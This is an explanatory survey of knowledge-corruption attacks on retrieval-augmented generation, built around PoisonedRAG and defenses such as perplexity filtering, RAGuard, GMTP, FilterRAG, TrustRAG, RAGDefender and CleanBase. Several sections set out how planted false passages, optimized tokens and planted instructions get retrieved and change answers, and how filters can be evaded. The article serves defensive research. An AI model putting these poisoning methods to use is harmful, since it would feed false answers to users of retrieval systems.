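# Defenses against knowledge corruption in retrieval-augmented generation: blocking retrieval or blocking persuasion

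## The two conditions a malicious passage must meet

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model that first receives passages fetched from a document collection. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced it in 2020. Without retrieval, a language model has only the knowledge it gained in training, which stops at a cutoff date and is limited in specialist fields. When the model lacks the knowledge to answer, it may produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. RAG supplies relevant text with each question, and the operator can update the collection without retraining the model. Bing, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use RAG, and companies build similar systems for their private documents.

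The method can also be manipulated, because anyone able to write to the collection can supply text that reaches the model as evidence. *Knowledge corruption* means planting documents in the collection so that the system gives an attacker-chosen answer to a chosen question. A planted passage is called a *malicious passage*, and all other passages are *benign*. To succeed, a malicious passage must reach the model and then change its answer. Published defenses are designed to prevent one or both of these events.

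### From a question to an answer

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), divides a RAG system into the database, the retriever and the generator.

Building the database starts with cutting documents into passages short enough to keep their main point clear and long enough to make sense. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together.

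When a question Q arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too and compares it with the vector of every passage T in the collection. The result is a similarity score:

S(Q, T) = Sim( f(Q), g(T) )

Here f encodes questions and g encodes passages (some retrievers use the same encoder for both), and Sim measures how close the two vectors are, for example by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that compares the question with each candidate more finely and reorders the list. The system then joins the question and the k passages into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer from it.

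For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" with k = 5, a passage about Sam Altman's appointment might score 0.82, one about OpenAI's products 0.70, and one about Apple's quarterly results 0.31 (these scores are invented). The first two probably make the top five and the third does not. A false sentence about who runs OpenAI can score as high as a true one, because both are about the same thing and the score does not depend on truth.

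### Knowledge corruption as a formal problem

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues; preprint 2024, USENIX Security Symposium 2025) gave the attack its standard formulation, and most later defenses use it as a test case. The attacker picks a set of M target questions and a target answer for each one ("Tim Cook" in the running example). The attacker may plant N passages per question but cannot read the rest of the collection, or inspect or query the language model. The attacker could plausibly plant these passages by editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news where a crawler will collect it, or working inside the company that owns the documents. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

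Write D for the original collection, Γ for the planted passages, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) for the k passages that the retriever returns for Q from the two together. The attacker wants to make this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) × Σ 1[ LLM( Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) ) = Rᵢ ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the model's answer to question Qᵢ is the target answer Rᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is therefore the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of target questions that get the attacker's answer. Experimenters usually measure it by checking whether the model's reply contains the text of the target answer. The maximization is constrained in that E must be whatever the retriever returns, so the attacker cannot give the model a passage directly.

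Under the constraint, a malicious passage P affects the answer to Q only if P belongs to E(Q; D ∪ Γ), so P must score higher than all but a few of the other passages. This is the *retrieval condition*. The objective also requires the model to produce the target answer once P is in its context. This is the *generation condition*, or persuasion for short. (Persuasion here refers only to a change in the model's output, not to belief.) In the example, the "Tim Cook" passage must rank in the top five, and the model must then write "Tim Cook" even if benign passages beside it name Sam Altman.

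Zou and colleagues use a stricter version of the second condition: the model should give the target answer when P is the only passage it sees. They reasoned that such a passage would also tend to produce that answer when other passages are present. They call both conditions necessary. The retrieval condition is, but the stricter persuasion condition is not, since a malicious passage could in principle work only in combination with a benign one. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) set out to build such cases. Of 311 candidates, 27 produced the target answer with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and only 7 of those needed the planted and the benign passage together. With a 70-billion-parameter model, none did. When Dahal and Xiong instead planted five PoisonedRAG passages per question, at least one passage was enough by itself in 96 of 96 successful attacks on one dataset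 and 91 of 92 on another. The stricter condition therefore describes well how these attacks work.

### Attacks that meet only one condition

PoisonedRAG's main result, obtained with 2023 models, is an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. The attacker planted five passages per question in a collection of 2,681,468 and had no access to the retriever, which returned five passages to Google's PaLM 2. The ASR was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and 91% on MS MARCO, which is built from web searches. Each figure covers 100 questions with short factual answers. Without an attack, the same system answered 70% of the Natural Questions set correctly, 80% of HotpotQA and 83% of MS MARCO. Hand-checking gave similar success rates to string search. For PaLM 2 the rate was 98% by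 hand and 97% by string search, and for GPT-4 it was 92% and 97%.

The damage was also limited to the targeted questions. The system retrieved malicious passages for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of those answers changed, so an operator monitoring general answer quality would not have noticed the attack.

Zou and colleagues ran five other attacks in the same setting, and the results show the two conditions separately. The table below gives the average *poison fraction*, the share of retrieved passages that are malicious, for Natural Questions.

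| What the attacker plants | Condition met | Poison fraction, Natural Questions | ASR, Natural Questions | ASR, HotpotQA | ASR, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself, with no answer | Retrieval only | 1.00 | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Meaningless text tuned to the retriever | Retrieval only | 0.99 | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Text tuned to a language model, ignoring the retriever | Not retrieval | 0.00 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
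| An instruction to give the target answer | Both, in part | 0.73 | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| A plain false statement | Both, in part | 0.48 | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | Both | 0.96 | 97% | 99% | 91% |

The passages in the first three rows fail almost completely. A passage that only repeats "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" fills every slot in the top five but gives the model no information.

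The fifth row matters more to a defender. Its attacker did nothing to satisfy the retriever, yet the false statements still took about half of the slots on Natural Questions and nearly all of them on HotpotQA, where the attack did slightly better than PoisonedRAG. A false statement about OpenAI's chief executive is likely to mention OpenAI and its chief executive, and that is often enough for it to rank well. A defense that depends on finding signs that a passage was optimized for retrieval will therefore miss some attacks.

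### Attack success as a product

If an attack can succeed only when a malicious passage is retrieved, its success rate factors exactly:

ASR = (chance of retrieval) × (chance of persuasion, given retrieval)

Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions, a malicious passage reaches the model for 90 of them, and the model gives the target answer in 80% of those cases. The attack success rate (ASR) is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. A defense that halves either retrieval or persuasion alone lowers the ASR to 36%. Halving both lowers it to 18%, provided that neither defense makes the other less effective.

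Either retrieval or persuasion can limit the success of measured attacks. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that plants one passage per question, and counted a success only if the passage was retrieved and the reply endorsed the target answer. Retrieval rates were 97% on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 99% on MS MARCO, while overall success rates were 82%, 82% and 40%. Dividing overall success by retrieval gives persuasion rates of about 85%, 82% and 40%, so nearly all of the difference in success between the datasets arose after retrieval.

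*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for planted instructions in a more realistic pipeline with a retriever and a reranker. Retrieval removed the attacked documents for roughly a quarter of the queries. Attacks optimized against the language model but not the reranker ended with success rates below 2%, while two other attacks stayed above 46%.

When an attack success rate is scored by string search, part of it may not be due to the attack, because the target answer sometimes appears in replies generated without any malicious passage. On HotpotQA, Dahal and Xiong counted 17 such replies in 100 before planting any passages.

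### Why the two factors are not independent

Blocking some malicious passages from retrieval can also make the rest less persuasive, because the model is more likely to give the target answer when malicious passages make up more of what it reads. The product leaves out this effect because it treats retrieval as a yes-or-no matter. Zou and colleagues measured the effect by fixing the number of retrieved passages at five and varying how many were malicious.

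| Malicious passages among five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison fraction | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| ASR, Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| ASR, HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| ASR, MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

The retrieval condition holds in every column. Only the fraction of poisoned passages changes, and the attack's success rate roughly doubles from left to right. This is likely because, with one "Tim Cook" passage among five, the model still has up to four benign passages to answer from.

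Suppose the retriever returns five malicious passages, a filter catches each with a probability of 80% independently of the others, and benign passages replace those it removes. At least one malicious passage survives for 67% of questions. Weighting the Natural Questions rates by how often one, two or more survive still gives an ASR of about 40%. The retrieval factor has dropped from 100% to 67% and the persuasion factor from 100% to 60%, although the filter did nothing to the model.

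Newer models follow the same pattern. Using PoisonedRAG's passages, Dahal and Xiong found that increasing the number of planted passages per question from one to five raised the smaller Llama model's ASR from 60% to 96% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 92% on Natural Questions. The 70-billion-parameter model was almost as vulnerable, with its ASR rising from 57% to 95% on HotpotQA.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, goes beyond the usual benchmarks to study a system that answers questions about British building rules. The retriever returned the malicious text every time, even when He planted only one passage. The attack's success rate kept rising as He planted more passages but reached only 22% at five, so persuasion was by far the harder condition to meet in that system.

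Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave models three passages directly, without a retriever. Each model was tested only on questions it had already answered correctly unaided. GPT-4o got 38% of these wrong with three benign passages, 42% when one of the three was misleading, 46% with two and 57% with three. This trend agrees with the other results, but the evidence is limited. GPT-4o was tested on 74 questions, so each of the first two increases amounts to about three answers, and the 38% error rate with benign passages shows that even these distracted the model. A smaller Llama model did no worse with three misleading passages than with two.

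An attack can still succeed when the poison fraction is low, however. A *single-document attack* plants one passage per question, so its poison fraction cannot exceed 20% when k is 5. Zhao and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG, limited to one passage, had success rates of 34%, 33% and 14% on the three datasets, while their own passage had rates of 82%, 82% and 40%. Both attacks used one passage, so the difference comes from the passage's content.

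### What the attacker knows

Published attacks also differ in whether the attacker has access to the retriever's internals (*white-box*) or not (*black-box*). White-box access is realistic when a system uses a publicly available retriever, but it helped PoisonedRAG little. With PaLM 2, the white-box version scored 97%, 94% and 90% on the three datasets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for the black-box version. The white-box passages filled slightly more of the top five on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but Zou and colleagues suspect that the tuning slightly damaged their meaning.

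Papers use these labels inconsistently, so comparisons between them need care. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) uses "gray-box" for attackers who exploit the retriever's internals. PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker cannot send the system any questions, while the black-box attacker of Zhao and colleagues may ask the live system six questions before planting anything.

An *adaptive attacker* knows how the defense works and adjusts to it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) repeats the usual standard in security research, that testing a defense only against attacks older than it establishes nothing. A filter that works only while attackers don't know what it looks for will fail once one of them reads the paper describing it. The reasoning resembles Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that a cryptographic system should stay secure even when its algorithm is fully public.

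Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, examined 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, including defenses against leaks as well as poisoning, and found that most evaluations used non-adaptive attacks. A low attack success rate in such a test shows only how well the defense works against attackers who were not trying to get past it.

### Where a defense can act

The earliest defense is to control who may add documents to the collection and record where each one came from. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) puts these controls in the first layer of its classification, ahead of filters on retrieved candidates and limits on what the remaining passages can do. Many operators cannot rely on provenance controls. *DenialRAG* (2026) assumes a defender who runs the whole system but does not control everything written to the collection, as is normal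 for anyone indexing the open web. That defender can still alter the question, the retrieved passages, the prompt or the answer.

| Point in the pipeline | What a defense does there | Condition it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Admits documents only from known sources | Retrieval |
| Question | Rewords the question before the search | Retrieval |
| Retriever and reranker | Changes the scoring so that malicious passages rank lower | Retrieval |
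| Retrieved passages | Removes passages that read unnaturally or resemble one another too closely | Retrieval, and persuasion through a lower poison fraction |
| Prompt and generation | Answers from each passage separately and combines the results, or gives suspect passages less weight | Persuasion |
| Answer | Checks the reply against the evidence or the model's own knowledge, and may withhold it | Persuasion |

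A filter that removes passages after retrieval still counts as blocking retrieval here, because the model never reads them. If the filter removes only two of three "Tim Cook" passages, it has failed to block retrieval for that question but has still made the wrong answer less likely.

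## Filtering passages by how natural their text is

Some malicious passages contain strings of words that no person would write, and a filter can remove those passages before the model reads them. The usual measure of naturalness is *perplexity*, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly.

### Perplexity

A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. For a passage of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, perplexity is

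PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose each token in a four-token text had a probability of 1/10. The perplexity is then 10, as if the model had faced ten equally likely options each time. If one of the four tokens had a probability of 1/100,000 instead, the perplexity would be 100. A filter sets a threshold and removes every passage above it.

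An attacker with access to the retriever's internals can search for tokens that raise a passage's similarity score. That score does not reward grammar, so the best tokens usually form gibberish, and a language model assigns each of them a very low probability. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that, on a set of questions from Quora, a perplexity filter easily detected text made with HotFlip, a common method of this kind, but was less effective against a newer method that produces more fluent text.

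A false fact raises perplexity far less. If a 60-token passage has a perplexity of 10, and replacing "Altman" with "Cook" makes that one token ten times less likely, the perplexity rises only to 10.4.

### Tests of plain perplexity

Zou and colleagues computed the perplexity of all benign passages in the collection and all PoisonedRAG passages, then plotted receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. An ROC curve shows, for every threshold, the share of malicious passages the filter catches and the share of benign passages it wrongly removes (the false-positive rate). Thresholds that caught most malicious passages also removed a large share of benign ones. GPT-4 had written the false claims, and the black-box passages contained no garbled text. The white-box passages contained some, which made them only slightly easier to detect.

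Perplexity-based detection can be worse than chance. The area under an ROC curve is the probability that a random malicious passage has a higher perplexity than a random benign one, so guessing scores 0.5. *ADMIT* (2025), which describes a fluent attack on automated fact-checking, reports an area of 0.23. The filter wrongly flagged over 60% of benign passages and missed more than 80% of malicious ones.

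Both papers name cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer, as the tool behind their scores. A tokenizer splits text into tokens but assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear which language model produced the figures. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 to test perplexity as a baseline for their own retriever defenses. Their attacker adds text to irrelevant documents so that the system retrieves them. The table gives the resulting perplexities for Natural Questions and for FiQA, a set of financial questions, with ranges covering four retrievers.

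| What the attacker adds | Perplexity, Natural Questions | Perplexity, FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (benign document) | 143 | 143 |
| Optimized tokens in one place | 113 to 5,726 | 86 to 466 |
| Optimized tokens spread through the document | 392 to 12,021 | 252 to 1,095 |
| The question itself | 119 | 100 |
| A fluent rewrite trained to rank well | 74 | 53 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that perplexity catches optimized text and misses natural text. It did miss natural text in all their tests, since both kinds scored lower than benign documents. But it did not always catch optimized text. In attacks on one retriever, Multilingual E5, documents with the optimized tokens in one place also had lower perplexity than benign documents on both datasets.

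### RAGuard: comparing two halves of a passage

Long passages can hide short stretches of gibberish. Suppose 10 tokens in a 60-token passage each have a probability of 1/100,000 and the other 50 each have a probability of 1/10. The whole passage then has a perplexity of 46. If all 10 unlikely tokens are in the first half, that half has a perplexity of 215, which is much easier to notice, and the second half has a perplexity of 10.

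RAGuard, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) present in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, uses this difference in four steps:

1. Retrieve 15 passages instead of 5, so that more benign ones are available.
2. Split each passage in two and compute the logarithm of each part's perplexity. Flag the passage if the first value minus the second is unusually high or low, or if the larger value is unusually high.
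3. Flag any passage that is unusually similar to the question, since malicious passages often copy its wording.
4. Remove every flagged passage and give the model the top five that remain.

RAGuard sets its thresholds using 1,000 passages sampled at random from the collection, and each threshold cuts off the most extreme 2.5%. There are four thresholds (two for the difference and one for each of the other tests), so RAGuard should remove up to 10% of benign passages by design.

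Retrieving more passages does not by itself stop PoisonedRAG, which still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions when Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages and used no filter.

Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on Natural Questions, MS MARCO, HotpotQA and two datasets that they extended with rewritten text. They used 100 questions per dataset and planted five passages per question. The results below are for PoisonedRAG. The middle column shows results for an existing method that measures perplexity over windows of text.

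| Dataset | Plain perplexity: malicious caught / benign lost | Windowed perplexity: malicious caught / benign lost | RAGuard: malicious caught / benign lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59% / 70% | 71% / 20% | 96% / 3% |
| MS MARCO | 58% / 40% | 72% / 20% | 92% / 4% |
| HotpotQA | 41% / 70% | 73% / 19% | 94% / 10% |

On two of the three datasets, plain perplexity filtering removed a larger share of benign passages than of malicious ones. RAGuard also caught at least 91% of malicious passages in three other attacks, which used planted instructions, passages tied to a trigger word, and passages meant to make the system refuse to answer.

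However, the false-positive figures are hard to reconcile with the method. RAGuard removes a passage if any test flags it, so adding a test cannot reduce the number of passages removed. Yet on Natural Questions, a version with only the difference and similarity tests removed 40% of benign passages, and the full version removed 3%. The two figures cannot both be right unless the thresholds changed between versions. The similarity threshold is also puzzling, because retrieved passages are the most similar to the question out of millions, and nearly all of them should exceed a threshold based on a random sample.

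The paper includes a theorem that guarantees a minimum share of correct answers, but the guarantee has little practical value because that minimum is never more than about 3% when the model is given five passages.

Cheng and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks, one using malicious passages that GPT-4 wrote and the other using malicious passages that people rewrote by hand. Across the three datasets above, RAGuard caught 93% to 95% of GPT-4's passages and 98% to 99% of the human ones, while removing 4% to 10% of benign passages. Surprisingly, a filter aimed at unnatural text caught human writing more often than optimized text, and the paper does not report which of the filter's tests was responsible. Neither attack was fully adaptive, because the attacker did not check passages against RAGuard's scores and keep those that passed.

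RAGuard also needs enough benign passages in the collection. Most questions had five or fewer relevant ones, and accuracy began to fall when the attacker planted more than seven passages per question.

### GMTP: testing the tokens that drive retrieval

Gradient-based Masked Token Probability (GMTP) looks only at the tokens that matter most to the retriever. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, reasoned that if an attacker inserted tokens to raise the similarity score, the score should depend heavily on them, and they should fit badly with the text around them. For each retrieved passage, the method works as follows:

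1. Measure the influence of each token t on the similarity score S(Q, T) as the length of the gradient, ‖∂S/∂eₜ‖, where eₜ is the vector that represents the token.
2. Keep the tokens with above-average influence, up to a maximum of ten.
3. Hide each of these in turn and compute the probability that BERT gives to the original token. BERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides.
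4. Average the five lowest probabilities, and remove the passage if the result is below a threshold. The threshold is one-tenth of the average for 1,000 questions' known relevant passages.

On Natural Questions with the DPR retriever, that average was 22.5%, so the threshold was about 2.3%. PoisonedRAG's passages scored 0.02% on average, and relevant passages scored 29%.

Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on 200 questions from each of the three main datasets, retrieving ten passages per question. GMTP removed at least 98.7% of the passages from white-box PoisonedRAG and all the passages from Phantom, which takes effect when the question contains a trigger word. It also removed at least 96.7% of the passages from *Adversarial Decoding* (2024), which uses a language model to keep optimized text readable. GMTP reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 80% to 3.5% with DPR.

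A plain perplexity filter with a threshold of 200 removed at least 99.6% of the first two attacks' passages, but between 2% and 87% of Adversarial Decoding's, depending on the dataset and retriever. The result for PoisonedRAG contradicts the 41% to 59% that Cheng and colleagues measured, although both teams used GPT-2. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues' passages contain more gibberish. They optimized 30 tokens per passage, whereas the white-box examples that Zou and colleagues print for Natural Questions have only about ten garbled words.

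GMTP removed 2% to 5% of benign passages, but it sometimes reduced answer accuracy by more than that. With the Contriever retriever and no attack, accuracy on MS MARCO fell from 71% to 59.5%, and a standard measure of how high relevant passages rank fell by a quarter. Accuracy fell by four points on Natural Questions and rose slightly on HotpotQA.

Kim and colleagues varied the number of optimized tokens but did not test an attacker who optimizes text against GMTP itself. The table covers 1,000 PoisonedRAG passages planted for Natural Questions. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

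| Optimized tokens per passage | Retrieved without a defense | Share GMTP removes | Passages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 50% | about 140 |
| 5 | 571 | 96% | about 21 |
| 10 | 678 | 99.9% | about 1 |
| 30 | 773 | 100% | 0 |

More optimization gets more of an attacker's passages retrieved when the system is undefended, but with GMTP in place, the attacker does best by hardly optimizing at all.

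Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may miss false text written without any optimization, which they did not test. They add that an attacker who writes such text cannot be sure it will be retrieved. This is true, but in Zou and colleagues' tests, plain false statements often ranked high enough to be retrieved.

### FilterRAG: measuring how densely a passage answers the question

In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) look for a different statistical sign, the repetition of words from the question and the target answer. A malicious passage tends to repeat these words because it has to match the question and state the target answer, while a benign passage usually covers a wider range of material.

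Their method, FilterRAG, first has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately. It then finds the words in the passage that are close in meaning to any word in the question or in that answer, and computes

Freq-Density = (total occurrences of matching words) / (number of different words in the passage)

If a passage about OpenAI's chief executive has 50 different words and the matching words occur 15 times, its density is 0.30. This is above the default threshold of 0.2, so FilterRAG removes the passage. A broader passage with 80 different words and 8 matching occurrences has a density of 0.10, so FilterRAG keeps it.

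A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a trained classifier. Its inputs are the density, the count of matching words, the passage's perplexity and the probability of the small model's answer.

Edemacu and colleagues tested both versions against PoisonedRAG on its three datasets. They arranged for each question to have two malicious and two benign passages, from which the filter had to leave two for the model. These are the black-box results with GPT-3.5:

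| Dataset | ASR: no defense / FilterRAG / ML-FilterRAG | Accuracy: no attack / FilterRAG / ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88% / 3% / 2% | 83% / 76% / 81% |
| MS MARCO | 82% / 9% / 6% | 86% / 82% / 85% |
| HotpotQA | 94% / 8% / 9% | 91% / 88% / 90% |

The remaining attack success rate is close to the background rate, since 1% to 8% of answers contained the target answer even without an attack. For RAGuard, Cheng and colleagues report 100% accuracy on Natural Questions without an attack, but the same model scored 83% here on the same 100 questions, which casts doubt on RAGuard's accuracy figures.

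The paper gives no false-positive rate, but the drop in accuracy at a lower threshold reflects the loss of benign text. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 cut the share of malicious passages given to the model from 6.5% to 0.5%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 62%. Accuracy was 85% with neither an attack nor a filter. Raising the threshold to 0.3 increased the malicious share to 23%.

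The test conditions favored the defense. A real attacker can fill every retrieved slot, leaving no benign passages to keep. The classifier also trained on malicious passages made in the same way and for the same questions as the test passages. Edemacu and colleagues tested no other attacks, including adaptive ones, though they note that synonyms could defeat the filter if it matched only identical words. Density also doesn't measure truth, so a short passage saying that Sam Altman runs OpenAI would score about as high as one naming Tim Cook.

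### Fluent text that is false

Perplexity and GMTP measure how well words fit together, and neither checks whether claims are true. Attackers can now easily produce fluent passages with a language model. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on web pages rewritten to gain prominence in AI search while keeping their facts. With a threshold set on benign documents, the filter flagged 15 of 616 rewritten pages and 252 of 5,544 benign ones. About 94% of the flagged pages were benign, and the number of rewritten pages among the top five results fell only from 345 to 341.

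A defender might instead try flagging unusually fluent text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies an attack that makes a system give unhelpful answers. On Natural Questions, its planted passages had an average perplexity of 12, with little variation, compared with 29 for benign ones. The planted text was also more fluent than the benign text on FiQA, but according to the paper, a filter against fluent text would penalize the most reliable legitimate passages there.

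Another option is to have a stronger model judge whether a passage is readable. *Adversarial Decoding* reports that GPT-4o was good at detecting passages from an earlier attack, which had low perplexity but made little sense, and produced few false positives. But GPT-4o could not filter out Adversarial Decoding's own passages without also rejecting many real ones.

These filters limit attackers who rely on optimized text, but PoisonedRAG works just as well without it. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a planted document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. They argue that no defense at the retrieval stage can detect that it is malicious, because a retriever encodes what a text is about, not the answer it will produce.

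## Filtering passages that resemble one another

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually produces near-copies, because every passage must match the same question and support the same false answer, and often a single language model writes them all. Embedding models place these passages close together. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity on MS MARCO of 0.976 between malicious passages and 0.309 between benign ones. *GuardRAG* (2026) tested 900 cases from three attacks and three datasets, and found that the malicious passages were closer to one another than to the benign ones in 896 of them. In 862 of the 900, a clustering algorithm put all the malicious passages in one cluster.

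Several defenses look for groups of passages that resemble one another and remove them. These defenses compare passages with one another, whereas the similarity test in RAGuard, by Cheng and colleagues, compares each passage with the question. Fluent writing does not help an attacker evade them. Planting more passages raises the attack's success rate but also makes the group easier to find.

### Exact duplicates

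The simplest filter removes identical texts. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, it computed a hash (a short code derived from the exact characters) of every text in the collection and deleted texts with matching hashes. The attack success rate (ASR) did not change on any of the three datasets. GPT-4 had written each false claim separately, so the wording always differed a little, and changing a single character produces a different hash. The filter would therefore keep both "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Tim Cook".

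### TrustRAG: splitting the retrieved passages in two

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, measure partial resemblance instead. TrustRAG has two stages, and only the first is a similarity filter (the second has the model compare the remaining passages with its own knowledge). The first stage works as follows:

1. Turn each retrieved passage into a vector with an embedding model.
2. Split the passages into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average.
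3. Treat a cluster of very similar passages as suspicious. The cosine similarity threshold is 0.85.
4. Check how much wording the passages in that cluster share, using a score called ROUGE-L. Remove the cluster if the overlap is high, and keep it if the overlap is low. The threshold is 0.25.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For two texts of equal length, the score is the length of that series divided by the length of the text. The two "Tim Cook" sentences above have seven words each and share "the CEO of OpenAI", so they score 4/7, or 0.57. "Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019" shares only the word "OpenAI" with each of them and scores 0.14.

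The wording check matters because K-means always returns two clusters, even when every passage is benign. Without the check, the filter removed 47% to 51% of benign passages when there was no attack. The check reduced this to 15% on Natural Questions, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS MARCO. These figures are for the SimCSE embedding model, and two other embedding models gave similar results.

The table shows PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA with five retrieved passages. The ASR figures are for Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model.

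| Passages planted per question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defense | – | 68% | 78% | 90% | 93% | 97% |
| ASR, first stage only | – | 54% | 5% | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| Benign passages removed | 18% | 20% | 19% | 16% | 9% | – |

The filter stops most attacks that plant two or more passages. The attack success rate was higher with four planted passages than with three or five for all three models and all three datasets, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain why. The filter makes no extra calls to the language model and increases the running time by 30% to 40%. Without an attack, it lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy on HotpotQA from 78% to 74%.

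### RAGDefender: estimating how many passages to remove

RAGDefender, the system that Kim, Lee and Koo built, also examines only the retrieved passages, but it first estimates how many are malicious. For questions that one passage can answer, it works like this:

1. Split the passages into two clusters by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every passage on its own and keeps merging the closest groups.
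2. Pick the five most important words across the passages, using a standard score based on word frequency. Count the passages that contain more than half of these words.
3. If most passages do, take the size of the larger cluster as the estimate N. Otherwise take the size of the smaller one.
4. List the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages (at least one pair). Each passage's score is the sum of sim² over the listed pairs it belongs to, where sim is the pair's cosine similarity.
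5. Remove the N passages with the highest scores.

Kim, Lee and Koo illustrate the method with four passages about the capital of France. Three falsely name Marseille, Strasbourg or Toulouse as the capital, and the fourth describes Paris as the heart of the country. The key words are "capital", "France" and "city". Each false passage contains at least two of them and the Paris passage contains one, so the estimate is the size of the larger cluster, three. The false passages have similarities of 0.33, 0.31 and 0.28 with one another and at most 0.14 with the Paris passage, so all three listed pairs are between false passages. The formula gives the false passages scores between 0.17 and 0.21 and the Paris passage a score of zero, so only the Paris passage remains.

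Questions that require several facts need a different estimate, because the benign passages cover different subjects and may not form a cluster. For these questions, RAGDefender counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both higher than for the whole set.

RAGDefender cut PoisonedRAG's success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2% on Natural Questions, with four malicious passages for every benign one. It took about 0.8 seconds per question without a GPU. RobustRAG, a defense that runs the language model on each passage separately, took about 12 times as long. Both halves of RAGDefender are necessary, since at six malicious passages per benign one, the average attack success rate was 5% with both, 34% with only the first and 52% with only the second.

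However, the result depends heavily on the surrounding system. At the same six-to-one ratio on Natural Questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had an ASR of 5% with a standard retriever but 62% inside BlendedRAG, which combines several kinds of search. On MS MARCO, RAGDefender lowered BlendedRAG's ASR only from 87% to 78%.

Kim, Lee and Koo report few false positives for RAGDefender. It wrongly grouped benign passages with malicious ones in 0.54% of cases when there were equal numbers of each, and accuracy without an attack fell by at most two points. However, it may remove a larger share of benign passages when malicious ones outnumber them. In the four-to-one test, each question had 20 malicious and 5 benign passages, and RAGDefender estimated an average of 21.4 malicious passages. If the reported detection rate of 94% is the share of malicious passages removed, the filter removed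 about 19 malicious passages and between two and three benign ones per question, or about half of the benign passages.

The single-passage version also always removes at least one passage, even when none is malicious, because both clusters contain at least one passage and N is therefore at least one. This did little harm in the tests on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, where only one benign passage contained the answer and the others were loosely related.

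### CleanBase: searching the whole collection

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, look for groups before anyone asks a question. Their method covers the entire collection:

1. Turn every document into a vector and link it to its ten most similar documents.
2. Take a random half of the links and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities. Delete every link whose similarity is not above μ + 2.5σ.
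3. Flag every document that belongs to a clique, meaning a group of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

If three "Tim Cook" passages are unusually similar even for nearest neighbors, they form a triangle in this graph and CleanBase removes all three. Without the second step, CleanBase flagged more than 99% of benign documents.

| Attack | Dataset | Malicious documents missed | Benign documents flagged | ASR before / after |
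|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Natural Questions | 10% | 1.8% | 88% / 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | HotpotQA | 1% | 4.0% | 97% / 6% |
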